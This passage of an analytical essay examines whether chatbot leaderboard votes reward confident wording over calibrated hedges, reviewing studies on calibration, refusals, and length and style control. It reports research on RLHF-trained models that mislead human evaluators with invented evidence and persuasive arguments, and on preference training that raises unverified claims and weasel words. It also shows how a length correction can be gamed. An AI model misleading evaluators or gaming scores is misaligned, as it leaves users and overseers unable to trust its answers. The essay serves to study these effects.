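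The overestimates partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that were difficult for the models, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%, and participants may have expected a more typical mix. That choice does not explain the low AUROC, which depends on whether people gave right answers higher ratings than wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability, measured by AUROC, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

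Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about an exam topic were no better than others at judging answers on it, or at most very slightly better. This is evidence against the idea that voters can rely on general familiarity with a subject. It is weaker evidence about specialists, since few participants had expert knowledge of these topics.

Hedges did help readers when they carried real information. The researchers simulated an honest model by keeping only the trials where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates then became better calibrated, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they now doubted. A hedge may therefore leave an Arena voter better informed but without a better answer, so she has little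 reason to feel that the hedged response served her better.

### Checking before voting

Unlike participants in the trivia experiment, who were told not to look anything up, an Arena voter can use a search engine, question both models further or consult a book. But the vote doesn't reward checking, and having an AI's answer to hand seems to make checking less likely. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on medical questions in which people with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. In another study it covers, participants trusted a chatbot over a web search because the chatbot's answers "sounded reasonable".

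*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers about documents. Source passages and explanations written by a language model both let people work more efficiently without reducing their overall accuracy, but people missed more of the AI's errors with the explanations. An ordinary chat answer usually comes with an explanation and no source passage, so voters get the kind of help that led people to miss more errors, unless they look for sources themselves.

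Even paid evaluators with a source text in front of them can misjudge an answer. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers and editors. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

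The researchers compared evaluators' decisions before and after training the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, usually from a reward model. One of their reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
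| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the reading task, random guessing would accept half of the wrong answers, so the evaluators did little better than chance even before the training. They had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. After the training they did worse than chance, because the arguments steered them towards the wrong option. They found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its reasoning more consistent.

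Voters act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so the formula changes slightly for people who check badly. If a share q of those who have formed a view believe the claim, the flat answer wins e + q(a − e) of their votes. With the illustrative numbers, the flat answer wins whenever more than 60% of them believe the claim. A persuasive argument raises q without making the claim more likely to be true. Training on the Arena-based reward raised by 9.4 percentage points the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct. An equal rise in q would give the flat answer another 4.7% of the votes.

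### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the training results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward models never received the passages. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding right.

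Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming task, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems.

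In a reply published with the critique as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team said that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents. That fairly describes many voters, but it is a less convincing defence of the paper's original claim to have studied standard training, since a developer who wanted accurate answers would try to supply the relevant text.

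The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading. It does less damage to the finding that matters here, because the evaluators were real people who had the passages in front of them and a cash incentive to be right, and they still accepted a large share of wrong answers. Even before the model had any preference training, they accepted 30% of its wrong programs, though they could test them.

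*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related effects using other methods. Preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%, but it also made unverified claims and empty rhetoric more common in a simulated marketplace. It also increased the use of weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid a clear commitment. Approval can therefore rise along with hedge-like language, as long as that language does not reveal what the model is unsure of.

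*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. In a small human study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics placement test judged solutions to competition problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. The explanations gave them no further help, but people with suitable training can evidently check answers well when they can work through the problem themselves.

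For their larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters, after finding that the models agreed moderately with the students. They followed one open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on grade-school mathematics problems. When raters had misjudged a wrong answer from the answer alone, explanations initially led them to the right verdict 72% of the time. After a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, this fell to 60%.

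Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped the human participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but it did not help these raters. The raters and tasks differed, so the results may be compatible. The experiments with human participants are the better guide to how people judge answers from the text alone.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to give the explanations that were least useful for judging their answers, mostly when those answers were wrong. If human voters respond the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the errors better models make, even though those models make fewer. The flat answer would then benefit from both a higher p and fewer voters who know when the claim is false.

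## Do people prefer confident answers? The evidence from votes and experiments

The bridge example assumed a value of 0.6 for c, the flat answer's win rate among voters who don't know whether the claim is true, and the result depended mostly on that value. To measure c properly, researchers would need to show such voters pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge. Some of the existing evidence comes from real votes on answers that differ in many ways at once, and the rest comes mainly from experiments in which people rated answers instead of voting between them.

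### What 10,000 Arena votes reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured voters' preferences most directly in *Feedback Forensics*. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the two answers in each of 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024. For each of 40 traits, such as being friendlier or making more confident statements, Gemini selected the answer that showed more of the trait or marked the trait as not applicable. The researchers then checked how often the voter had picked the answer with more of each trait.

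They report the result as a number called strength, which has two parts. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of choices agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini saw the answers in random order, so chance agreement is one half and kappa becomes 2 × agreement − 1. It is 1 if voters always choose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they choose it half the time and −1 if they never do. The other part is relevance, the share of battles in which Gemini picked one answer as having more of the trait. Then

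strength = kappa × relevance

Multiplying by relevance keeps rare traits from topping the list. For example, when one answer was more offensive than the other, it won about 87% of the votes, but this happened in only 70 of the 10,000 battles, so the strength is 0.005.

The win rates in this table follow from the published kappas.

| Trait | Battles where the answers differed | Win rate of the answer with more of it | Strength |
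|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | +0.17 |
| Length | 96% | 58% | +0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | +0.11 |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | +0.10 |
| Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| Refusing to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |
| Avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |

The more openly uncertain answer in a pair won roughly 41% of the decided votes. The other answer's 59% matches the flat answer's share in the first worked example only by coincidence, since that example compared two answers that make the same claim.

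Strength also translates into Arena score. Suppose a model has more of a trait whenever the two answers differ on it, and all its other battles are even. Its overall share of the votes is then 50% plus half the strength. That gives 55% for confident statements, a lead of about 35 points, and 47.5% for admitting uncertainty, a deficit of about 17 points. Both figures assume that the trait itself swayed the voters, which correlations can't establish.

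### What the labels leave uncertain

Voters gave some weight to accuracy, since the answer that Gemini rated more correct won 68% of the time. But Gemini is not a reliable fact-checker. Two of the researchers labelled 101 battles by hand on ten traits. In the battles where both researchers and Gemini found a difference in correctness, Gemini agreed with the researchers' combined verdict only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

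Confidence is also hard to label. When both researchers saw a difference in confidence between two answers, they agreed on which was more confident 67% of the time, compared with 89% for length. The ten traits they checked did not include acknowledging uncertainty. The results also depend on which model does the labelling. Findeis and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat with the older GPT-4o on 500 Arena prompts. Gemini labelled the newer model's statements as less confident (−0.12), but Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them as far more confident (+0.44).

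Gemini also tended to pick the same answers as more correct, more confident, longer and better formatted, so a voter who only wanted a long answer would appear to favour confidence too. Each strength is a simple correlation with no adjustment for length or accuracy. The 62% win rate for confident answers therefore does not prove the first premise of the charge, which is about equally accurate answers.

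Voters' reasons might help separate these traits, but they weren't recorded. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o guess the reasons behind 18,319 earlier Arena votes from the text of the answers. It cited clarity for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%, often giving two reasons for the same vote. Fifty people who reviewed a sample endorsed its guesses more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing at strangers' motives. These reasons don't settle whether voters dislike doubt, because a voter who finds an answer clearer when it gives a name without adding "probably, although sources are thin" is also voting against a hedge.

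### Refusals within the uncertainty figure

An answer that says "I can't help with that" may count as acknowledging a limitation, and voters plainly dislike refusals. The published rates are enough to calculate how much of the apparent penalty for uncertainty could be due to refusals.

At those rates, 1,000 battles without ties would include 270 in which one answer is more openly uncertain, and that answer would win 111 of them. In 70 battles one answer would refuse, and it would win about 9. If every refusal also counts as the more uncertain answer, the other 200 uncertain answers would win 102 times, or 51%. Refusals would then account for the entire penalty, and voters would have no objection to an answer that states its doubts and still answers the question.

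Refusals and uncertain answers are unlikely to overlap completely, because many refusals are based on policy and express no uncertainty. If half of the refusals were counted as uncertain answers, the remaining uncertain answers won about 45% of their battles. Depending on the overlap, that win rate could be anywhere from 41% to 51%. Excluding evasive answers as well could raise it further, since the answer with the more avoidant tone won only 17% of the time.

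### Other raters and other prompts

Findeis and colleagues applied the same method to two more datasets. In PRISM, collected in late 2023, people from many countries talked to chat models, often about their values or controversial topics. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two non-experts. The last row of this table shows the result of the calculation above for each dataset, assuming complete overlap.

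| Win rate of the answer that... | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| refuses | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| acknowledges more uncertainty | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| acknowledges more uncertainty, without refusals | 51% | 60% | 50% |

People prefer confident statements in all three datasets, but their dislike of admitted uncertainty is clear only on Arena. Answers that admit uncertainty also do better where refusals do better, as one would expect if many answers have both labels. Refusals may win in MultiPref because some of its prompts come from data for training models to be harmless, where refusing may be the right response. Three datasets are too few to prove the pattern, but it fits the view that voters penalize answers more for failing to answer the question than for expressing doubt.

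Experts in MultiPref favoured broadly the same traits as non-experts, but less strongly. Their preference for length had strengths of 0.30 and 0.32, against 0.37 for both sets of non-experts. Confidence is not among the five traits on which the groups differed most, so they differed on it by at most 0.06. That limit is loose, because the overall strength for confidence in MultiPref is also only 0.06. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the preference for confidence, since experts favoured confident statements with a strength of 0.21 in a separate run on 1,000 comparisons with a different labelling model.

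A preference for confident answers can reorder a leaderboard only if models differ in how much they admit uncertainty. Findeis and colleagues compared ten newer models with GPT-4o and found hardly any difference in this trait using Gemini's labels, with strengths between −0.06 and +0.02. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena differed from the public release by only −0.03. If the whole Arena penalty for admitting uncertainty were real, it would separate the two most different of the ten models by about 5 points. With Claude's labels, the strengths ranged from −0.18 to +0.20, and the gap would be about 24 points.

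Confident statements could change the order more. The same rough calculation gives a gap of 50 points or more with either set of labels, although the two labelling models put different chat models at the extremes.

The Arena and PRISM votes are at least two years old, and the strength of each measured preference depends on the answers people had to choose between. If today's models express doubt more usefully, or refuse less often, the figures could be quite different.

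### Answers with a deliberately changed tone

Ordinary votes can't separate the effect of tone from that of content, so Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone themselves. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to the requests. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, as if the model knew the topic well.

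Separate groups of crowd workers rated the quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, marked errors in them, and rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error, because the instructions given to the models might have changed how many mistakes they actually made.

More assertive answers received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so the link can't come from one rater's general impression of an answer. But Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since an answer may sound assertive because it is good. Authoritative answers were rated only slightly higher than answers written without any instruction, while cautious answers fell below them by a wider margin and received the lowest ratings of all.

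The crowd workers also missed more factual errors in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowd workers marked more errors in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is not fully independent. Even so, the results directly support the second premise, that people often miss errors stated confidently, and show that a cautious tone can make a more accurate answer look less accurate.

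The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people dislike well-judged hedges, because the cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors, but some of the other answers were plainly less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, the same model's answer disclaimed much knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marked this answer down was right to do so, because the model could produce a recipe and the disclaimer was therefore false rather than calibrated.

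A model can also sound less assertive without being lower in quality. Command 52B sounded less assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Command is made by Cohere, where two of the three authors worked, but outside crowd workers gave the ratings.

In an earlier round with 900 answers and no instructions about tone, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, far more than a factual error did.

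### A wrong answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals alongside false answers. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. In some groups the refusals gave a reason, either that the AI didn't have enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

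People were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. On the five-point scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones. The reported averages imply that false answers scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals, a gap about twice as large. Refusals without a reason averaged just over 1.2, barely above the lowest possible score. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 in the groups that saw two refusals, but had no reliable effect in those that saw four.

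Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to refusals despite recognising the false ones as less accurate. That is true on average, but it doesn't mean people chose answers they knew to be wrong. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5, and false answers scored 0.8 lower than true ones, so the false answers must have averaged about 3.1. A score in the middle of the scale suggests that participants thought many of the false answers might be right. Preferring such an answer to none is reasonable, especially in a study where nobody had to act on it.

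Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a system earns more trust in its answers by sometimes refusing to give one. Participants judged its answers to be no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of a system that never refused. They had no reason to judge otherwise, because half of the definite answers were false in every group, however often the system refused. A model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would make fewer mistakes in its remaining answers, but we don't yet know whether people would notice and reward this.

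Refusals did not significantly lower people's overall opinion of the system either. The final evaluation combined 13 items, including trust, usefulness and willingness to use the system again, and was about the same in all five groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. Arena collects votes on particular pairs of answers, where refusals do worst, rather than overall opinions of a model after 18 questions, where refusals had little effect.

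The experiment tested only complete refusals, with no best guess attached, so it suggests how a plain "I don't know" would fare against a guess. It doesn't show whether people prefer a flat claim to one hedged with "probably".

### What people say they want

People might vote for confident answers because they want confidence, or because they want accurate answers but can't tell which ones are accurate. PRISM offers some evidence, since its participants stated their priorities before rating any answers. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100, about the same as helpfulness and well above creativity, at 70.

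*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these statements with the participants' behaviour. The three researchers, who had earlier tracked the rising standards of Arena's voters, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, each of whom had scored several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Their regression held the prompt, person and model constant and estimated how the score varied with each feature of the text.

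Length had the largest effect, with an increase of one standard deviation adding 5.6 points. The same increase in refusal or disclaimer language subtracted 2.1 points. Phrases that urge caution made no detectable difference (0.05 points). When Chen and colleagues compared two answers from the same model later in the conversation, longer answers still did better and answers with refusal language still did worse, but both effects were smaller.

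The list of refusal and disclaimer phrases contains wordings such as "as an AI" and "I'm sorry, but", and the caution list consists mostly of safety advice, such as telling the reader to be careful or consult a professional. Neither list includes hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". The penalty therefore applies to refusals and blanket disclaimers, and the result for caution phrases does not show that hedges go unpenalized.

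Participants who prioritised factual answers more did not respond more strongly to answers dense in names and numbers, which the study used as a rough measure of factual content. They did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as factual, although the estimate is imprecise. Of the 12 textual features in the study, length was most strongly associated with perceived factuality. People may therefore want accurate answers and still reward long ones, because they take length as a sign of accuracy. A confident tone could have the same effect, but Chen and colleagues did not measure it, and none of the seven priorities they analysed concerns honesty about uncertainty.

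### Liking, trusting and relying on an answer

A vote or a satisfaction score measures how much someone likes an answer. Trust is how likely they think it is to be right, and reliance means acting on it without checking. A hedge can make people like and trust an answer less but still leave them better off.

Model X made five of its ten claims at 80% confidence and five at 40%. A reader who relies on all ten accepts four errors. A reader who takes the hedges seriously relies only on the five 80% claims and accepts one error, though she has to check the other five herself. She relies on half as many claims, but 80% of them are right instead of 60%. If the model had hedged five claims at random, she would have done the same amount of checking, but still only about 60% of the claims she relied on would have been right.

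Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Relying less on the model helps people only if they do so mainly when its answers are wrong. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this can happen if the wording matches the model's internal confidence. But this benefit may not win votes, since people in the refusal experiment tended to be more satisfied with answers when they thought the AI was more confident.

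Nahar and colleagues review research in which people did not necessarily react badly when an adviser expressed uncertainty, and sometimes saw advisers as more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. In another study they cite, people considered AI systems that withheld predictions in uncertain cases just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made predictions.

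These findings suggest that people can appreciate well-placed doubt when they see a source make many predictions, but an Arena voter sees no such record.

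## Length, formatting and tone, and what style control corrects

An Arena voter has to judge from the two answers on her screen. Before checking any facts, she can see which is longer, which has headings and lists, and which sounds friendlier. Several studies have measured how much these features affect votes, and since 2024 leaderboards have statistically corrected for some of them. If the correction works for length, it might also work for confidence.

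### How much length moves votes

Longer answers win far more often than shorter ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with a rival model's. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

These raw figures may exaggerate the effect of length, because stronger models often write longer answers. Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of the text, such as word count and bold type, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance, and word count was the best predictor by far. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the AUROC fell to 0.585 and the coefficient for word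 count dropped by 76%. Much of the apparent advantage of long answers therefore came from the strength of the models that wrote them.

An AUROC of 0.585 is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Two equally strong models can still give answers of different quality to the same prompt, and the longer or better-organised answer may deserve to win.

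Arena's answers have become longer, with more bold text and emoji. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, compared battles from the summer of 2024 with battles from April to July 2025. The average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. The share of answers with an emoji rose from 2% to 15%.

### Adding style to the regression

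LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. The method starts by measuring the difference in length between the two answers as a share of their combined length:

length difference = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Few readers would notice the gap in the longer pair, while in the shorter pair one answer is twice as long as the other. LMSYS applies the same formula to the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, then rescales all four differences to make them comparable.

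In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that model A beats model B, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, equal a − b, the difference between the two strengths. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × list difference + γ₄ × bold difference

The regression estimates the four style coefficients, γ₁ to γ₄, together with the models' strengths. It can separate the effect of length from strength because the relative length of a model's answers varies from battle to battle. The published scores use only the strengths, so they estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

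| Feature | All four features | Length only | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | – | 0.056 |

If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, being one standard deviation longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would then get 56% of the votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points in Arena score. A difference of one standard deviation in lists is equivalent to only about 5 points.

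Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long, so the list term includes part of the length effect. A correction for confidence would have the same problem, since confident answers also tend to be longer and better formatted.

### Which models rose and fell

Style control changed some models' ranks substantially. The table shows their ranks on all prompts and on those LMSYS labels as hard.

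| Model | All prompts, before | After | Hard prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

LMSYS counts Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts. Its score may have risen more than its rank suggests, because rank depends on how many rivals are clearly ahead.

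Grok-2-mini fell 12 places when style control corrected the ranking for four easily counted features of length and formatting. The drop supports part of the charge's third premise, that the ranking keeps voters' biases and that models differ enough for those biases to matter. Both claims were true of length and formatting in the uncorrected ranking. Style control weakens the case against the corrected ranking, but only for the features it includes.

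### Positive tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash read the chat and rated the tone of each model's responses on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

| Tone | Coefficient | Win rate against a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
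| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

Tone looks more important in the win rates than in the regression coefficients. The regression controls for answer length and for which model wrote the answer, while the win rates do not. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, and no tone had an effect more than a fifth as large. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004), so they seem to accompany winning answers rather than help them win.

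Very negative answers did surprisingly well. Arena suggests that some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a model that obliges. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 that Meta had customized for human preference were among the models that fell after the correction, while Claude 3.7, which wrote in a more subdued style, rose.

Gemini's instructions defined a neutral tone as calm, factual and objective, which is how many people would describe a careful answer. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. But sentiment is different from confidence, since both cheerful and neutral answers can admit doubt or claim certainty.

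Sentiment is also different from accuracy. LMArena's example of a very positive answer is a reply to a question about which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. In a cheerful tone, the model names James Dean, adds emojis and anecdotes about the dog, and lists three sources. The right answer appears to be William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. Sentiment control would reduce the credit this answer earned for its enthusiasm, but would not correct for the false name or the model's certainty.

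### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A similar correction exists for language models that choose between answers in place of people. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

The regression predicts the judge's choice from three things: which model is being compared with the baseline, the difference in length, and how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. The length term flattens out, so an extra 500 words matter less when an answer is already much longer than its rival. The researchers set the length difference to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all instructions.

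The correction was tested on GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline. The model was told to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and the win rates compare those answers with its ordinary ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One sentence in the prompt could change the same model's raw win rate by 41 percentage points, and the correction reduced this difference to about 10. The remaining penalty for concise answers may mean that the correction is incomplete, or that the short answers left out something useful.

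Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that it made the machine judge agree better with human voters, but not that it made the ranking a better measure of accuracy, because the Arena ranking used for comparison predated style control and had its own length bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's voters may focus on surface features instead of factuality.

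A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to brevity and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

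### Which corrections leaderboards use

Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time. Unlike LMSYS, it uses the raw difference in token counts, so it treats a gap of 20 tokens the same in short and long answers. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that other, unmeasured differences could explain the result. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. Extended thinking takes time, but it also helped Claude models on difficult prompts, so controlling for loading time may remove the effect of better answers as well as the effect of the wait.

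Arena appears to apply style control to ordinary chat rankings by default. In August 2025, it announced that its search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was standard elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

The features that style control adjusts for seem to have changed little since 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, describes the data kept for style control as counts of tokens and formatting marks. It also found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. In April 2025, LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to all categories, but the released data include no labels for tone and no measure of stated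 confidence.

### Long answers can be better answers

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, so it can't prove that length caused the votes. In its example, a model that works through a reasoning question may be more likely to reach the right answer, and its response will also be longer. If voters choose that response because it is right, the regression may still attribute some of their votes to its length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials in which length and formatting vary independently of content.

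Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the vote. Their method assumes that people want to compare models at equal length. That makes sense when the extra length is padding, but less sense when an answer is long because it covers what the user asked. A developer may train a model to explain more, and the explanations may win votes because they are useful. Whether a leaderboard should remove that advantage depends on what it is supposed to measure.

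Some of the length effect is clearly undeserved. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But a regression with one length coefficient applies the same average correction to padding and to useful detail. It also applies that correction to every kind of prompt, although Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists help most when people are looking for information or practical advice.

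Length control can even penalize a hedge. Suppose one model names the engineer who designed a bridge in 10 tokens, and another uses 20 because it adds "probably" and a remark about thin sources. Under LMSYS's formula, this difference counts as much as one between 500 and 1,000 tokens. The regression treats the extra length as an advantage for the hedged answer and lowers its model's estimated strength to compensate. Most Arena answers are much longer, so the effect on the whole ranking is probably small, but it is largest for short factual answers, where a hedge matters most.

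### A correction for confidence

Adding confidence to the regression would be technically easy. LMSYS notes that its staff can make style features as complicated as they want, and mentions words associated with refusal and features that a language model extracts from the text.

Caoui has already built a statistical model of Arena votes with such a term. A language model labelled each answer as assertive, neutral or tentative, and Caoui estimated the effects of these labels on votes together with those of length, formatting, readability and sentiment. On average, voters strongly disliked tentative answers. This is better evidence for the first premise than the simple correlations from Arena votes described earlier, because it controls for other features of the text and for the general quality of each chat model.

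Caoui's draft does not prove that voters penalise hedges on equally accurate answers, because it accounts for accuracy through each model's benchmark scores and overall quality, without checking individual answers. If models hedge more when they are wrong, some of the dislike of tentative answers may be a justified dislike of errors. The tentative label also covers phrases such as "You could try", which may be polite suggestions rather than expressions of doubt.

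Suppose, however, that Arena could measure the stated confidence of each answer perfectly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the other style terms, the corrected regression would be

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ × (confidence A − confidence B)

To see what this would achieve, we can compare Model X from the earlier example with two rivals that make the same ten claims. Model X was right on four of its five 80% claims and two of its five 40% claims. Model F states all ten claims flatly, with a confidence of 1. Model Z swaps X's two confidence levels, giving 40% to the group with four right answers and 80% to the group with two.

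If γ is 1 and voters respond only to confidence, F beats X in 55% of battles over the claims that X states with 80% confidence, and in 65% of battles over the others. F's overall win rate is about 60%, a lead of 69 points. The confidence term explains this whole lead, so the correction removes X's penalty for hedging and gives F and X equal scores.

But Z benefits just as much. Its average confidence is also 60%, so it too ends up level with F and X, although it hedges the wrong claims. A fourth model that attached 40% confidence to all ten claims would lose to X by about 35 points in the raw votes. The correction would erase that deficit too, even though voters have good reason to dislike a model that hedges everything. A confidence term removes the average advantage of assertive wording, but it gives no credit for hedging the right claims.

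### Why the correction needs known answers

To tell X from Z, the regression needs to know which claims are right. Let "right" be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The regression then becomes

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ × (confidence A − confidence B) + ρ × (right A − right B) + δ × (confidence A × right A − confidence B × right B)

The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of confidence depend on correctness. Each additional unit of confidence changes the log-odds by γ when the answer is wrong and by γ + δ when it is right. The averages for the three models show why this term is necessary.

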